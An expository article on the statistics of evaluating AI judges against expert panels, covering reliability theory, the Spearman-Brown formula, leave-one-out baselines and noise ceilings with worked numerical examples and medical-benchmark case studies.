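# Leave-one-expert-out baselines and noise ceilings: the statistics of comparing an AI judge with a panel of experts

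## Expert panels, reliability and the limit on agreement

An AI judge is a language model that grades work such as essays, legal answers or the output of other models. Researchers usually test a judge by asking a panel of human experts to rate the same items and measuring how closely the judge agrees with them. Because the experts also disagree with one another, no judge can agree perfectly with all of them, so its score needs a reference point. One common reference point, the leave-one-out baseline, averages how well each expert agrees with the rest of the panel. Another, the noise ceiling, comes from computational neuroscience and is the highest expected score that any predictor could reach against the experts' noisy ratings. Both rest on a theory of measurement error that psychologists began developing in 1904.

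Suppose five experts and an AI judge each score the same 100 reports from 0 to 10, and the judge's scores correlate at 0.65 with the panel mean. Whether that is good depends almost entirely on how closely the experts agree with each other. If any two experts' scores correlate at 0.8, a typical expert correlates at 0.87 with the mean of the other four, and the judge is clearly worse than a typical expert. If any two correlate at only 0.2, a typical expert correlates at 0.32 with the mean of the other four, and the judge does about twice as well.

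### Signal and error

Those figures come from a model that fits on one line:

rating = signal of the item + error of the expert

The signal is the average score a report would get from an unlimited number of such experts. The error is the difference between one expert's score and the signal. The model assumes that errors average zero, are unrelated to the signal and are independent across experts. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) makes the same assumptions about the people who grade student essays.

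Write S for the variance of the signal across the N items and E for the variance of one expert's error. Single-expert reliability is the share of the variance in one expert's ratings that comes from the signal:

R1 = S / (S + E)

R1 can be estimated from the correlations between experts, even though nobody observes the signal. *Reliability* (Revelle and Condon, 2014) credits this method to the psychologist Charles Spearman. Two experts' errors are independent, so their ratings move together only because of the signal, and the covariance of the two sets of ratings is S. Each set has variance S + E, so the correlation between the two experts is S / (S + E), which is R1. With five experts there are ten pairs, and the average of the ten correlations estimates R1.

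The signal can differ from the truth because it includes any bias the experts share. If all five experts overrate long reports, a judge that also overrates them scores higher as a result. Revelle and Condon point out that averaging test scores, however many there are, does not remove a systematic bias.

R1 also depends on how much the items vary, so an R1 from one study does not carry over to another set of items. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook on staff selection, gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.50 in one group of people and 0.87 in a group whose scores have twice the standard deviation. The error is the same size in both groups, but the wider spread of scores raises the reliability. By the same arithmetic, the same experts could look very unreliable on 100 nearly identical reports and very reliable on 100 reports that range from useless to excellent.

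Independence is the most worrying assumption. Revelle and Condon quote the psychometrician Truman Kelley, who wrote in 1942 that "the reliability coefficient has embodied in it a belief or point of view". *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners (2026)* shows what can go wrong. Three examiners and 26 language models graded 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. On ten answers, all 29 raters gave similar grades. On the other five, one examiner followed a different reading from the other two. That looks like a dispute about what the grading rules require, and adding more examiners of either school would not average it away. For now, the model treats all disagreement as random error.

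### The Spearman-Brown formula

Most studies score a judge against the mean of several experts, and a mean is more reliable than any one of the ratings in it. Averaging k experts leaves the signal alone, since every rating contains it in full. The errors partly cancel: the mean of k independent errors, each with variance E, has variance E/k. So the panel reliability, the signal's share of the variance in a mean of k experts, is

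Rk = S / (S + E/k)

Now measure variance in units that make the total for one expert equal to 1. Then S = R1 and E = 1 − R1, and

Rk = R1 / (R1 + (1 − R1)/k)

Multiplying top and bottom by k gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

Rk = k R1 / (1 + (k − 1) R1)

The derivation uses only the division of the error variance by k, but it requires every expert to track the same signal with the same amount of error. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, an online tutorial from visual neuroscience, explains this condition for the original case of test items.

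Spearman and William Brown originally worked on mental tests, not expert panels. They wanted to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its two halves. Spearman's *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (1910) and Brown's 1910 paper on experiments with groups of London schoolchildren aged 11 to 12 appeared next to each other in the *British Journal of Psychology*. Traub (1997), in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, thinks the two men reached the result independently and finds Brown's proof more elegant. The employment handbook, by contrast, names the formula after Spearman alone and calls "Brown's formula" a mistake.

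Traub recounts that Brown argued against the assumption that measurement errors are random, and in 1913 published data that he thought disproved it. Spearman replied that his corrections applied only to accidental errors, and that an investigator who found linked errors should design a better experiment. A researcher with a panel of experts can try to do this, for instance by keeping the experts from seeing each other's scores, but that won't remove errors the experts share because they trained at the same school.

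From here on, the running example uses R1 = 0.5, which means that signal and error contribute equally to one expert's ratings. The formula then simplifies to Rk = k / (k + 1), which gives 0.67 for two experts, 0.80 for four and 0.90 for nine. Adding a second expert raises reliability by 0.17, while adding five experts to a panel of four raises it by only 0.10.

### How noise lowers a perfect score

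Imagine a judge that knows the signal of every report exactly. Its covariance with a mean of k experts is S, because the experts' errors have nothing to do with the signal. Its own standard deviation is √S, and that of the mean is √(S + E/k). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of

√(S / (S + E/k)) = √Rk

So in the running example the perfect judge correlates at √0.5 = 0.71 with a single expert. No predictor of the signal can do better, because the rest of that expert's variance is error that can't be predicted from the report.

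| Experts in the mean (k) | Panel reliability Rk | Correlation of a perfect judge, √Rk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Psychologists call this loss attenuation, and it lowers an imperfect judge's correlation by the same factor. If a judge correlates at c with the signal, and its errors are independent of the experts', it will correlate at c × √Rk with the mean of k experts. Dividing that correlation by √Rk recovers c. The judge that correlates at 0.65 with the mean of five experts has c = 0.65 / 0.91 = 0.71. One expert's correlation with the signal is √R1, also 0.71, so the judge tracks the signal about as well as one expert does.

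Spearman introduced this backwards calculation in 1904. Karl Pearson had found correlations of about 0.5 between brothers, for both mental and physical characteristics. Spearman argued that the mental measurements were noisy and put the true correlation for mental ability at about 0.8. Pearson answered, in a passage that Traub reprints, that the formula must be wrong because it sometimes gave correlations above 1. Spearman replied that sampling error could produce such values, and he advised setting them to 1. Dividing a judge's score by an estimated ceiling can also give a value above 1.

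When experts are very noisy, the limit on agreement is low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale (2026)*, an audit of AI judges that measure performance on occupational tasks, split the human raters within each occupation into random halves 200 times. The median correlation between the two halves' occupation scores was 0.049, which implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full set of raters. The limit is the square root of that reliability, so even a judge with perfect knowledge of every occupation would be expected to correlate at only about 0.30 with the raters' scores. The audit treats the figure as dependent on assumptions, and it is also very uncertain, since the interval around the half-sample correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which gives limits from 0.14 to 0.40. For scores of whole occupational families, the reliability was 0.731 and the limit about 0.85. The same judge could therefore appear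 useless for ranking occupations but good at ranking families.

### Measures of agreement

Everything so far concerns correlation. Studies of AI judges use at least five measures:

- Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict.
- Cohen's kappa takes the percent agreement of two raters and discounts what chance would produce: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).
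- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce, for any number of raters and for categories, ranks or numbers.
- Macro-F1 compares one set of labels with a reference, takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each category, and averages the categories with equal weight.
- Pearson correlation, the measure in the running example, is the strength of the straight-line relation between two sets of scores.

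The choice of agreement statistic is partly practical. Cohen's kappa handles two raters at a time, so *DeepSurvey (2026)*, which tests a judge of machine-written literature surveys, computes it for each pair and averages the results. *Tiny Moves (2026)* uses Krippendorff's alpha because it also works for larger groups.

The measures also differ in what they count as agreement. Pearson correlation ignores a constant offset, so a judge that scores every report two points too high keeps its correlation of 0.65, while its percent agreement may fall sharply. The same raters can also get quite different values on two measures. In *M-GATE (2026)*, a multilingual benchmark with a five-point scale, three human annotators had an alpha of 0.69 and came within one point of each other 79% of the time. A judge's 0.75 on one measure therefore can't be compared with a human 0.69 on the other.

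The limit √Rk is exact only for Pearson correlation. Uto also applies it to quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. This extension requires the judge's scores to have the same mean and variance as the reference scores.

### Three numbers that pass for human agreement

Papers on AI judges often compare the judge's score with a figure for "human agreement". That figure may be any of three quantities, each with its own formula under the model.

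Pairwise agreement is the correlation between two individual experts, R1. The leave-one-out baseline correlates each held-out expert with the mean of the other n − 1. Both sides of that comparison contain error, so noise lowers the correlation twice, to √(R1 × Rk) with k = n − 1. The noise ceiling against the full panel mean is √Rk with k = n, because only the reference is noisy. For five experts:

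| R1 | Pairwise agreement | Leave-one-out baseline | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

In the middle row, a judge at 0.65 is well above pairwise agreement, about level with a held-out expert and far below the ceiling. A paper's abstract could truthfully include any of these comparisons. The first is the misleading one, because the judge is measured against the mean of five experts, while each expert in a pair is measured against only one noisy colleague. The choice of benchmark matters most when the experts are noisiest, because the gaps between the three benchmarks are widest then.

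Uto measured this distortion by simulating 1,000 essays with known true scores from 0 to 10 and two graders who made random errors. He ran the simulation 100 times at each of five noise levels. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, a perfect grader reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.89 against the mean of the two graders, while the two graders reached only 0.68 with each other. At 3 points, the noisiest level, the figures were 0.80 and 0.48. At that level, a system could match the agreement between the two graders, which essay-scoring research has often treated as the ceiling, and still score about 0.3 below a perfect grader.

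Real ratings show the same spread. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026), a single-author company preprint, uses an archive in which about 80 trained raters scored learners' spoken English. For fluency, the rank correlation (a correlation of orderings, not of scores) averaged 0.393 between two raters and 0.621 between one rater and the consensus. The ceiling was 0.99, because a mean of about 80 raters has almost no error. Uehara's automatic scorer reached 0.818 against the consensus, which is about twice the correlation between two raters, well above that of an average rater with the consensus, and about 83% of the ceiling.

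The archive also allows a rough check of the model. The reliability of the 80-rater mean implies an R1 of 0.371, close to the observed pairwise value of 0.393. From the implied R1, the formula predicts 0.60 for one rater against the consensus, and Uehara measured 0.62. But the median rater reached 0.733, well above the average, so a minority of raters must agree with the consensus much less than the rest do. The model does not account for this minority because it assumes that every expert has the same amount of error.

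Inconsistent terminology makes these comparisons harder to follow. The "single-human ceiling" in Uehara's title is the 0.621, which the scorer and many of the raters exceeded. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions (2026)* computes both a leave-one-out figure and a reliability-based limit and calls both "noise ceilings". *DeepSurvey* uses "human leave-one-out" for the agreement among the experts who remain after one is removed, and does not score the removed expert. To interpret a judge's score of 0.65, a reader needs to know who was compared with whom and how many experts were on each side of the comparison.

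## The case for comparing a judge with a held-out expert

An AI judge that grades reports does work that a human expert would otherwise do. People who favour the leave-one-out baseline therefore compare the judge's score with the score that expert would get on the same test, with the same reports, the same measure of agreement and a reference made from other experts' ratings. If the judge scores lower, the difference is how much agreement with the profession is lost by using the judge instead of the expert.

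The calculation assumes very little because its only input is the ratings. It does not require an estimate of the signal, independent errors or equally noisy experts. It also works for any measure, since a researcher who scores the judge with macro-F1 or Cohen's kappa can score an expert with the same code. If the measure penalizes mistakes in a rare category heavily, that penalty applies to both the judge and the expert.

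### The calculation

For a panel of n experts, the procedure has four steps:

1. Remove expert j from the panel.
2. Build a reference from the ratings of the remaining n − 1 experts.
3. Score expert j against that reference, with the measure used for the judge.
4. Repeat for every other expert and average the n scores.

Take four experts who each score five reports from 0 to 10:

| Expert | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Report 5 |
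|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Start with expert A. The other three gave report 1 scores of 2, 4 and 5, which average 3.67. Their means for all five reports are 3.67, 2.67, 6.00, 6.00 and 6.67. A's scores average 5, and so do these means, so the deviations from the average are −2, 0, −1, 1 and 2 for A and −1.33, −2.33, 1, 1 and 1.67 for the reference. Multiplying the deviations report by report and adding up the products gives 6. The squared deviations add up to 10 for A and 12 for the reference, so the correlation is 6 / √(10 × 12) = 0.55. The other three experts go through the same steps:

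| Held-out expert | Mean of the other three, reports 1 to 5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.67, 2.67, 6.00, 6.00, 6.67 | 0.55 |
| B | 4.00, 3.00, 5.33, 6.33, 6.33 | 0.71 |
| C | 3.33, 3.67, 5.00, 6.00, 7.00 | 0.70 |
| D | 3.00, 3.67, 5.67, 5.67, 7.00 | 0.60 |

The leave-one-out baseline is the average of the four correlations, 0.64.

Suppose an AI judge gave the reports 3, 4, 5, 5 and 8. Its correlations with the same four references are 0.77, 0.73, 0.92 and 0.93, an average of 0.84, so it agrees with each expert's colleagues better than the experts themselves do, though five reports are far too few to trust this result. Scoring the judge once against the mean of all four experts is simpler and gives 0.86, but that reference is slightly less noisy than the one each expert was compared with.

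Step 1 matters because if A's ratings stay in the reference, A's errors appear on both sides of the comparison and inflate the correlation. In the running example of five experts with R1 = 0.5, an expert correlates at 0.63 with the mean of the other four, but at 0.77 with the mean of all five. If all five experts guessed at random, each would still correlate at 0.45 with the mean of all five.

### Ways to build the reference

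A mean suits scores, but many judges give verdicts such as pass or fail. If every report with a score of 5 or more passes, the same table becomes:

| Expert | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Report 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| B | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| C | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| D | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |

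One option is to compare each expert with the majority vote of the other three. Whichever expert is left out, that vote is fail, fail, pass, pass, pass. A matches it on three reports, B and C on all five, and D on four. That is 17 matches in 20 comparisons, so the baseline is 85% agreement.

A researcher could instead compare the held-out expert with each remaining colleague separately and average the results. A agrees with B on three reports, with C on three and with D on two, which is 53% on average. B and C each average 80% and D averages 67%, so the baseline is 70%, which is 15 points lower than before for the same verdicts. This version is just pairwise agreement, because it averages over every pair of experts, counting each pair twice. It is a fair standard for a judge whose score is also an average over individual experts, but not for a judge scored against the majority vote.

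Panels of three raise a further problem, because the two experts who remain after one is held out can disagree, leaving no majority. Scoring each expert against the majority of all three would not help, because whenever the other two disagree, the third expert's own vote decides the majority. That expert would then automatically agree with the reference on the items that are hardest to judge.

Adjudication solves this by giving disputed items to someone outside the panel, but the labels for those items then depend on one person's opinion. In the table, B, C and D disagree only about report 1. If an adjudicator sided with D and passed the report, A's agreement would fall from 60% to 40%.

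### The expected baseline

Although the baseline needs no model of the noise, the model of signal and error predicts where it should fall. The held-out expert's rating is the signal plus an error with variance E. The reference is the signal plus an average of n − 1 errors, with variance E/(n − 1). No error appears on both sides, so the covariance is S. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of

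S / (√(S + E) × √(S + E/(n − 1)))

Since S = √S × √S, this splits into two factors:

√(S / (S + E)) × √(S / (S + E/(n − 1))) = √(R1 × R(n − 1))

The first factor comes from the noise in the held-out expert's ratings and the second from the noise in the reference. With five experts and R1 = 0.5, R4 is 0.8 and the expected baseline is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63.

For a panel of three or more experts who share some signal but don't agree perfectly, R(n − 1) lies between R1 and 1. Substituting these two limits into the formula shows that the baseline lies between R1, which is pairwise agreement, and √R1, which is the correlation between one expert and the signal. With a panel of two, the baseline equals R1 because the reference is a single colleague. In the running example, the limits are 0.50 and 0.71, and the baseline is 0.58 for three experts and 0.67 for ten.

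The six pairwise correlations in the four-expert table average 0.52. From that average, the formula predicts a baseline of 0.63, close to the 0.64 found by direct calculation. Most of this agreement is arithmetic and not evidence for the model, because when experts' scores have similar spreads, their pairwise correlations largely determine how well each expert correlates with the mean of the others. If a paper reports only pairwise correlations, a reader can therefore use the formula to estimate what a held-out expert would have scored.

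### Physician baselines in medical benchmarks

Several recent medical benchmarks compare an AI judge with physicians. A chatbot answers a health question, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion on a checklist. Physicians make some of the same decisions, so researchers can score both.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, used a true leave-one-out design. Their 159 cases, three for each of 53 conditions, were based on laboratory reports and produced 1,296 decisions about one chatbot's answers. Three chief physicians who had not helped write the criteria each made all the decisions independently. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. The physicians' macro-F1 scores were 0.913, 0.918 and 0.883, with a mean of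 0.904. The judge, which runs on the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.930, but against the majority vote of all three physicians.

The study also set a rule for accepting the judge, which required either that its macro-F1 be no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores or that its 95% confidence interval contain their mean. The judge passed on the first condition. It did not meet the second because its whole interval, from 0.915 to 0.945, was above the physicians' mean.

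The second condition is too easy to meet, because having less data widens the interval and so makes a pass more likely. A judge with a score of 0.87 and an interval from 0.83 to 0.91 would be acceptable despite scoring below all three physicians.

The most persuasive evidence for the baseline is in the breakdown by type of criterion:

| What the criterion checks | AI judge | Mean of physicians |
|---|---|---|
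| Identifying clinical information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Clinical calculation | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Matching evidence to the case | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Applying the evidence | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Clinical recommendation | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |

If the researchers had required a macro-F1 of 0.9 for each type, the judge would have failed on applying evidence and on recommendations, where it scored higher than the physicians, and passed on critical errors, the only type where it scored lower. A physician's score falls when the decisions get harder, but a fixed threshold stays the same. The difference on any one type is uncertain, though. The judge's interval for critical errors runs from 0.825 to 0.970, and Zhao and colleagues decline to treat its higher scores on the two evidence types as an advantage.

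Several other medical benchmarks draw on OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), whose physician baseline is almost entirely pairwise. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed its 60,896 physician verdicts and found that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physicians. Holding out one of the two leaves a single physician as the reference. Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as the judge and between 0.57 and 0.73 for physicians with one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. The judge therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves.

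*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese health care and used the same kind of baseline. Two physicians judged each case. On the 911 criteria that had the same wording for both, their macro-F1 with each other was 0.756 (the paper calls this balanced F1). The researchers chose this agreement as their reference line before they compared nine candidate judges. All nine scored higher, from 0.795 to 0.851.

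The comparison favours the judges. Each physician was compared with one colleague, while the judges were compared with adjudicated labels, in which a further review had settled the two physicians' disagreements. Against those labels the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge, but these scores are too high because the physicians' own verdicts went into the labels. The best judge thus scores well above the physicians' agreement with each other and slightly below their two scores against the labels. None of these three figures is what a held-out physician would score. Measuring that would require another physician who judged the same answers and had no part in the labels.

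Hisada and colleagues also ran a smaller check with English-language judges on 52 cases that overlap with HealthBench's physician data. The judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, lower than the physicians' agreement with each other, which was 0.728. The language and the answers were different, so the reference may not explain the whole reversal. Still, this result is a good reason to doubt that all nine judges outdo a Japanese physician.

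*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also reports a pairwise figure. Two physicians assessed 292 criteria from 50 cases and reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 with each other, against 0.76 for the judge. The paper mistakenly calls 0.89 the "theoretical upper bound" for the task. If two physicians each make independent errors on 6% of criteria, they agree with each other on about 89%, but a judge that made no errors would agree with either of them on 94%.

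Pairwise comparisons can be fair when the judge is scored against the same references as the humans. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts on the same 82,500 decisions from two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45. The two sets of verdicts had an average macro-F1 of 0.772. They then scored each judge against both groups and averaged the two results. GPT-5.1 reached 0.759, and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, reached 0.777, or 0.826 after training on physicians' verdicts. Nobody is held out from a panel here, but each group is compared with the other just as a judge is. Zheng and colleagues call the human figure a "realistic reference point", which is a much weaker claim than calling it an upper bound and is easier to defend.

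### Whether a typical expert is a high enough standard

The main objection to the leave-one-out baseline is that it measures the typical member of one panel, not the best score a judge could get. In the running example, a judge at 0.65 beats the baseline of 0.63, but a judge that matched the signal exactly would score 0.91. The baseline also drops as the experts get worse. With R1 = 0.2, a score of 0.32 is enough to match a held-out expert, so a weak judge can look good against a careless panel.

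The average can also be unrepresentative of most experts. Suppose that four of five experts each correlate at 0.73 with the rest of the panel and the fifth at only 0.17. The baseline is the average of these correlations, 0.62, so a judge at 0.68 would beat it while doing worse than four of the five experts.

Defenders of the baseline can reply that a hospital considering an AI judge has to choose between the judge and a physician, and the signal is not an option. If physicians agree poorly with their colleagues, a low baseline accurately describes what the hospital gets now. A ceiling of 0.91 would not change the choice if no available person or machine came near it.

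They can also partly answer the worry about relying on one particular panel. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. A different group of physicians would probably have been about as strict overall, though they might have disagreed about different cases. Publishing every expert's score, as Zhao and colleagues did, easily fixes the problem with averages. A hospital that could employ the best of the three physicians in their study can then compare the judge with that physician's score of 0.918 instead of the average of 0.904.

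The reply is convincing when the judge would replace one expert. If it would replace a committee of three, the fair comparison is with the majority vote of three held-out experts, which is harder to beat and takes a larger panel to measure. A developer whose judge already beats the average expert needs to know whether further work could still improve the score, and the average expert's performance doesn't show that.

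## The case for a noise ceiling: the best score any predictor could reach

In the running example of five experts with R1 = 0.5, a held-out expert correlates at 0.63 with the mean of the other four, while a judge that measured the signal without error would correlate at √R4 = 0.89. The expert's correlation is lower because of the expert's own error, which a judge need not share. If a developer stops improving the judge at 0.63, it will be about as noisy as a single expert.

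People who favour a noise ceiling want to measure that avoidable loss. Uehara's automatic scorer of spoken English beat an average rater by a wide margin, but only the ceiling showed that the scorer could still improve.

A ceiling also helps a developer decide what to do when scores level off. Suppose three versions of a judge score 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88 against the mean of five experts. If R1 is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.91, so the judge is nearly as good as can be measured with these ratings, and the developer would do better to pay for more experts. If R1 is 0.8, the ceiling is 0.98 and the judge still has faults worth finding. The developer can't distinguish these cases by checking whether the judge beats the leave-one-out baseline, because the latest version beats it in both. The baseline is 0.63 in the first case and 0.87 in the second.

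### From repeated sounds to panels of experts

Neuroscientists met this problem when predicting how the brain responds to a stimulus. A neuron responds a little differently each time the same sound plays, so even a perfect model of the sound's effect would miss part of every recording. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) briefly review the remedies in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. In 2002 Sahani and Linden, who were studying the auditory cortex, introduced a measure of how much of the stimulus-related variance, or signal power, a model captures. In 2004 Hsu, Borst and Theunissen introduced the normalised correlation, which divides a model's correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation possible. They estimated this maximum by splitting the repeated recordings into halves, correlating the halves and applying the Spearman-Brown formula. In 2016 Schoppe and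 colleagues showed how to calculate this maximum directly from signal power, without splitting the recordings.

All of this also applies to a panel of experts. A stimulus becomes an item, and a trial, meaning one run through the stimuli, becomes an expert. Signal power is the variance S. Neuroscientists can collect more repeats, because they can show somebody the same picture 80 times, while few studies can afford 80 physicians.

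The noise ceiling most similar to one for an expert panel comes from *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014). In this kind of analysis, researchers record a person's brain activity for each picture in a set and calculate how much the activity differs between each pair of pictures. With 92 pictures, that produces a list of 4,186 dissimilarities per person. A model of vision predicts the same list, and its score is its average correlation with the individual people's lists. People's lists differ, so no prediction can match them all. The same limit applies to an AI judge when researchers correlate its scores with each expert's ratings and average the results.

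Nili and colleagues define the noise ceiling as the correlation the unknown true model is expected to reach, given the noise in the data. In the signal-and-error model of a panel, the true model is the signal, and its expected correlation with a single expert is √R1, which is 0.71 in the running example.

### A lower and an upper bound

We can't observe the signal, so we can't directly compute its correlation with the ratings. Nili and colleagues instead estimate a lower and an upper bound on that correlation, using two approximations of the signal.

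The lower bound is the leave-one-out baseline, which correlates each person with the mean of the others. For five experts it is 0.63. This is below the ceiling of 0.71 because the mean of four experts still contains some error.

Researchers who test AI judges treat the held-out expert as the competitor and the mean of the other four as the reference. Nili and colleagues do the reverse. Correlation is symmetric, so both get 0.63. But a perfect judge scores 0.89 against a mean of four experts and 0.71 against a single expert, so 0.63 is far below the maximum in the first set-up and fairly close to it in the second.

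For the upper bound, each expert stays in the mean. Expert j's rating is the signal plus an error with variance E. The mean of all n experts is the signal plus the average error, and expert j's own error makes up 1/n of that average. The two therefore share the signal and a bit of error, and their covariance is S + E/n. The variance is S + E for the expert and S + E/n for the mean, so the correlation is

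(S + E/n) / (√(S + E) × √(S + E/n)) = √((S + E/n) / (S + E))

With the total variance of one expert's ratings set to 1, this becomes

√(R1 + (1 − R1)/n)

For five experts with R1 = 0.5, the result is √(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.77.

This bound is too high because the mean of five is overfitted. It contains the errors of the same five experts whose ratings it is used to predict. It would not contain a sixth expert's errors, so its correlation with that expert's ratings would be √(R1 × R5) = 0.65, well below 0.77 and also below the true ceiling.

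| R1 | Lower bound | True ceiling, √R1 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The table gives the bounds for five experts. As the panel grows, the lower bound rises and the upper bound falls. For ten experts with R1 = 0.5, they are 0.67 and 0.74.

If all the experts are equally noisy and the measure is Pearson correlation, the average pairwise correlation estimates R1, and its square root estimates the ceiling. The bounds are still worth computing because they also work for measures that have no such formula. The upper bound also follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds even if the model of signal and error is wrong.

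### The best possible prediction

The upper bound is a true maximum only if the stand-in used to compute it agrees with the experts, on average, at least as well as any other set of scores could.

For Pearson correlation, the best set of scores is the mean of the experts' standardised ratings. Standardising means subtracting each expert's average and dividing by that expert's standard deviation. If z_j is expert j's standardised ratings and p is any judge's standardised scores, their correlation is the average of p × z_j over the items. Averaging this correlation over the experts gives the average of p × z̄ over the items, where z̄ is the mean of the experts' standardised ratings. This average is largest when p is proportional to z̄, and its maximum is the standard deviation of z̄.

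That standard deviation depends only on the average pairwise correlation, r̄. The variance of a mean of n standardised ratings is (n + n(n − 1) r̄) / n², so the highest possible average correlation is

√(r̄ + (1 − r̄)/n)

This has the same form as the upper bound derived from the model, with the observed r̄ in place of R1, but it holds for any panel without an assumption about errors.

In the worked example for the leave-one-out baseline, four experts scored five reports from 0 to 10. Their pairwise correlations average 0.52, so no set of scores could have an average correlation with the four individuals above √(0.52 + 0.48/4) = 0.80. The lower bound on the ceiling is the leave-one-out figure, 0.64. The AI judge's average correlation with the individual experts is 0.69, which is between the bounds, so the judge may already be perfect or a developer may be able to improve it.

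Standardising matters when experts use the scale differently. If one expert's scores run from 0 to 10 and everyone else's from 4 to 6, the plain mean mostly follows that one expert. Its average correlation with the panel can then fall short of the maximum, and using that correlation as the upper bound would set the bound too low.

Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the ratings have to be converted to ranks before they are averaged. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, in which 864 people arranged pairs of faces, six pairs at a time, by how different the two faces looked. Each set of pairs was judged by 12 people. For the upper bound, the researchers averaged the ranks from all 12 people, ranked the averages and correlated the result with each person's ranking. For the lower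 bound, they left the person being compared out of the average.

Some measures, such as Kendall's tau-a, have no formula for the best prediction. Tau-a is the share of item pairs that two raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nili and colleagues start from the mean ranks and search step by step for the ordering with the highest average tau-a. Tau-a is slow to compute, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) introduced a faster alternative, rho-a.

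Nili and colleagues accepted tau-a's slower computation because Spearman correlation can favor models that predict many ties. They simulated brain data from a known true model and compared it with cruder models that only sorted pictures into categories, so many of their dissimilarities were equal. On Spearman correlation, two of the crude models scored significantly higher than the true one, and all three fell within the estimated ceiling range. On tau-a, the true model scored higher than every rival and was the only one to reach the range. A judge that gives only three grades could get the same undeserved advantage on Spearman correlation. For Pearson correlation under the model, the truth gets the best score any predictor could reach, but this is not so for every measure.

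### One expert or the panel mean as the reference

The bounds bracket the ceiling for agreement with a single expert, which is 0.71 in the running example regardless of panel size. Most studies of AI judges instead score the judge against the panel mean. The ceiling for that comparison is √Rn, which is 0.91 for five experts and rises as the panel grows.

The two are easy to confuse, and the mistake can be serious. The judge that correlates at 0.65 with the mean of five experts appears to fall within the bracket from 0.63 to 0.77, so a careless researcher could announce that it had reached the noise ceiling. But the ceiling for correlation with the five-expert mean is 0.91. Scored against one expert at a time, the same judge would average only about 0.50, clearly below the bracket.

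### Five ways to estimate the ceiling

Maier and colleagues compare five estimators that brain researchers use. Two estimate the ceiling for a predictor scored against the mean, and three estimate the ceiling for one scored against a single trial. The table restates them for a panel and applies them to the four experts and five reports.

| Estimator | Target | Calculation | Result for the four experts |
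|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half with Spearman-Brown | √Rn | √(2ρ / (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the means of two halves of the panel | 0.91 |
| Across-trial variance | √Rn | √((V − W/n) / V), where V is the variance of the panel mean across items and W the variance among experts on an item, averaged over items | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out correlation | √R1 | Correlation of each expert with the mean of the others | 0.64 |
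| Trial-to-mean correlation | √R1 | Correlation of each expert with the mean of all | 0.80 |
| Leave-one-out prediction | √R1 | Correlation of each expert with a regression forecast based on the others | Too few reports |

The across-trial variance method follows from the model. The panel mean has variance V = S + E/n. The signal in a single report is the same for all the experts, so the variance of their scores on it estimates the error variance E. Subtracting E/n from V leaves S, and S/V is the reliability of the panel mean. For the four experts, V is 1.93 and the variance among experts averages 1.43, so E/n is 1.43/4 = 0.36. The reliability is therefore (1.93 − 0.36) / 1.93 = 0.81, and its square root is 0.90.

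Before calculating the ceiling, the researcher has to subtract each expert's own average. Otherwise, a strict expert's low scores will count as noise, even though a constant offset doesn't affect a correlation. The variance among experts also needs n − 1 in the denominator, because dividing by n underestimates the noise and makes the ceiling too high.

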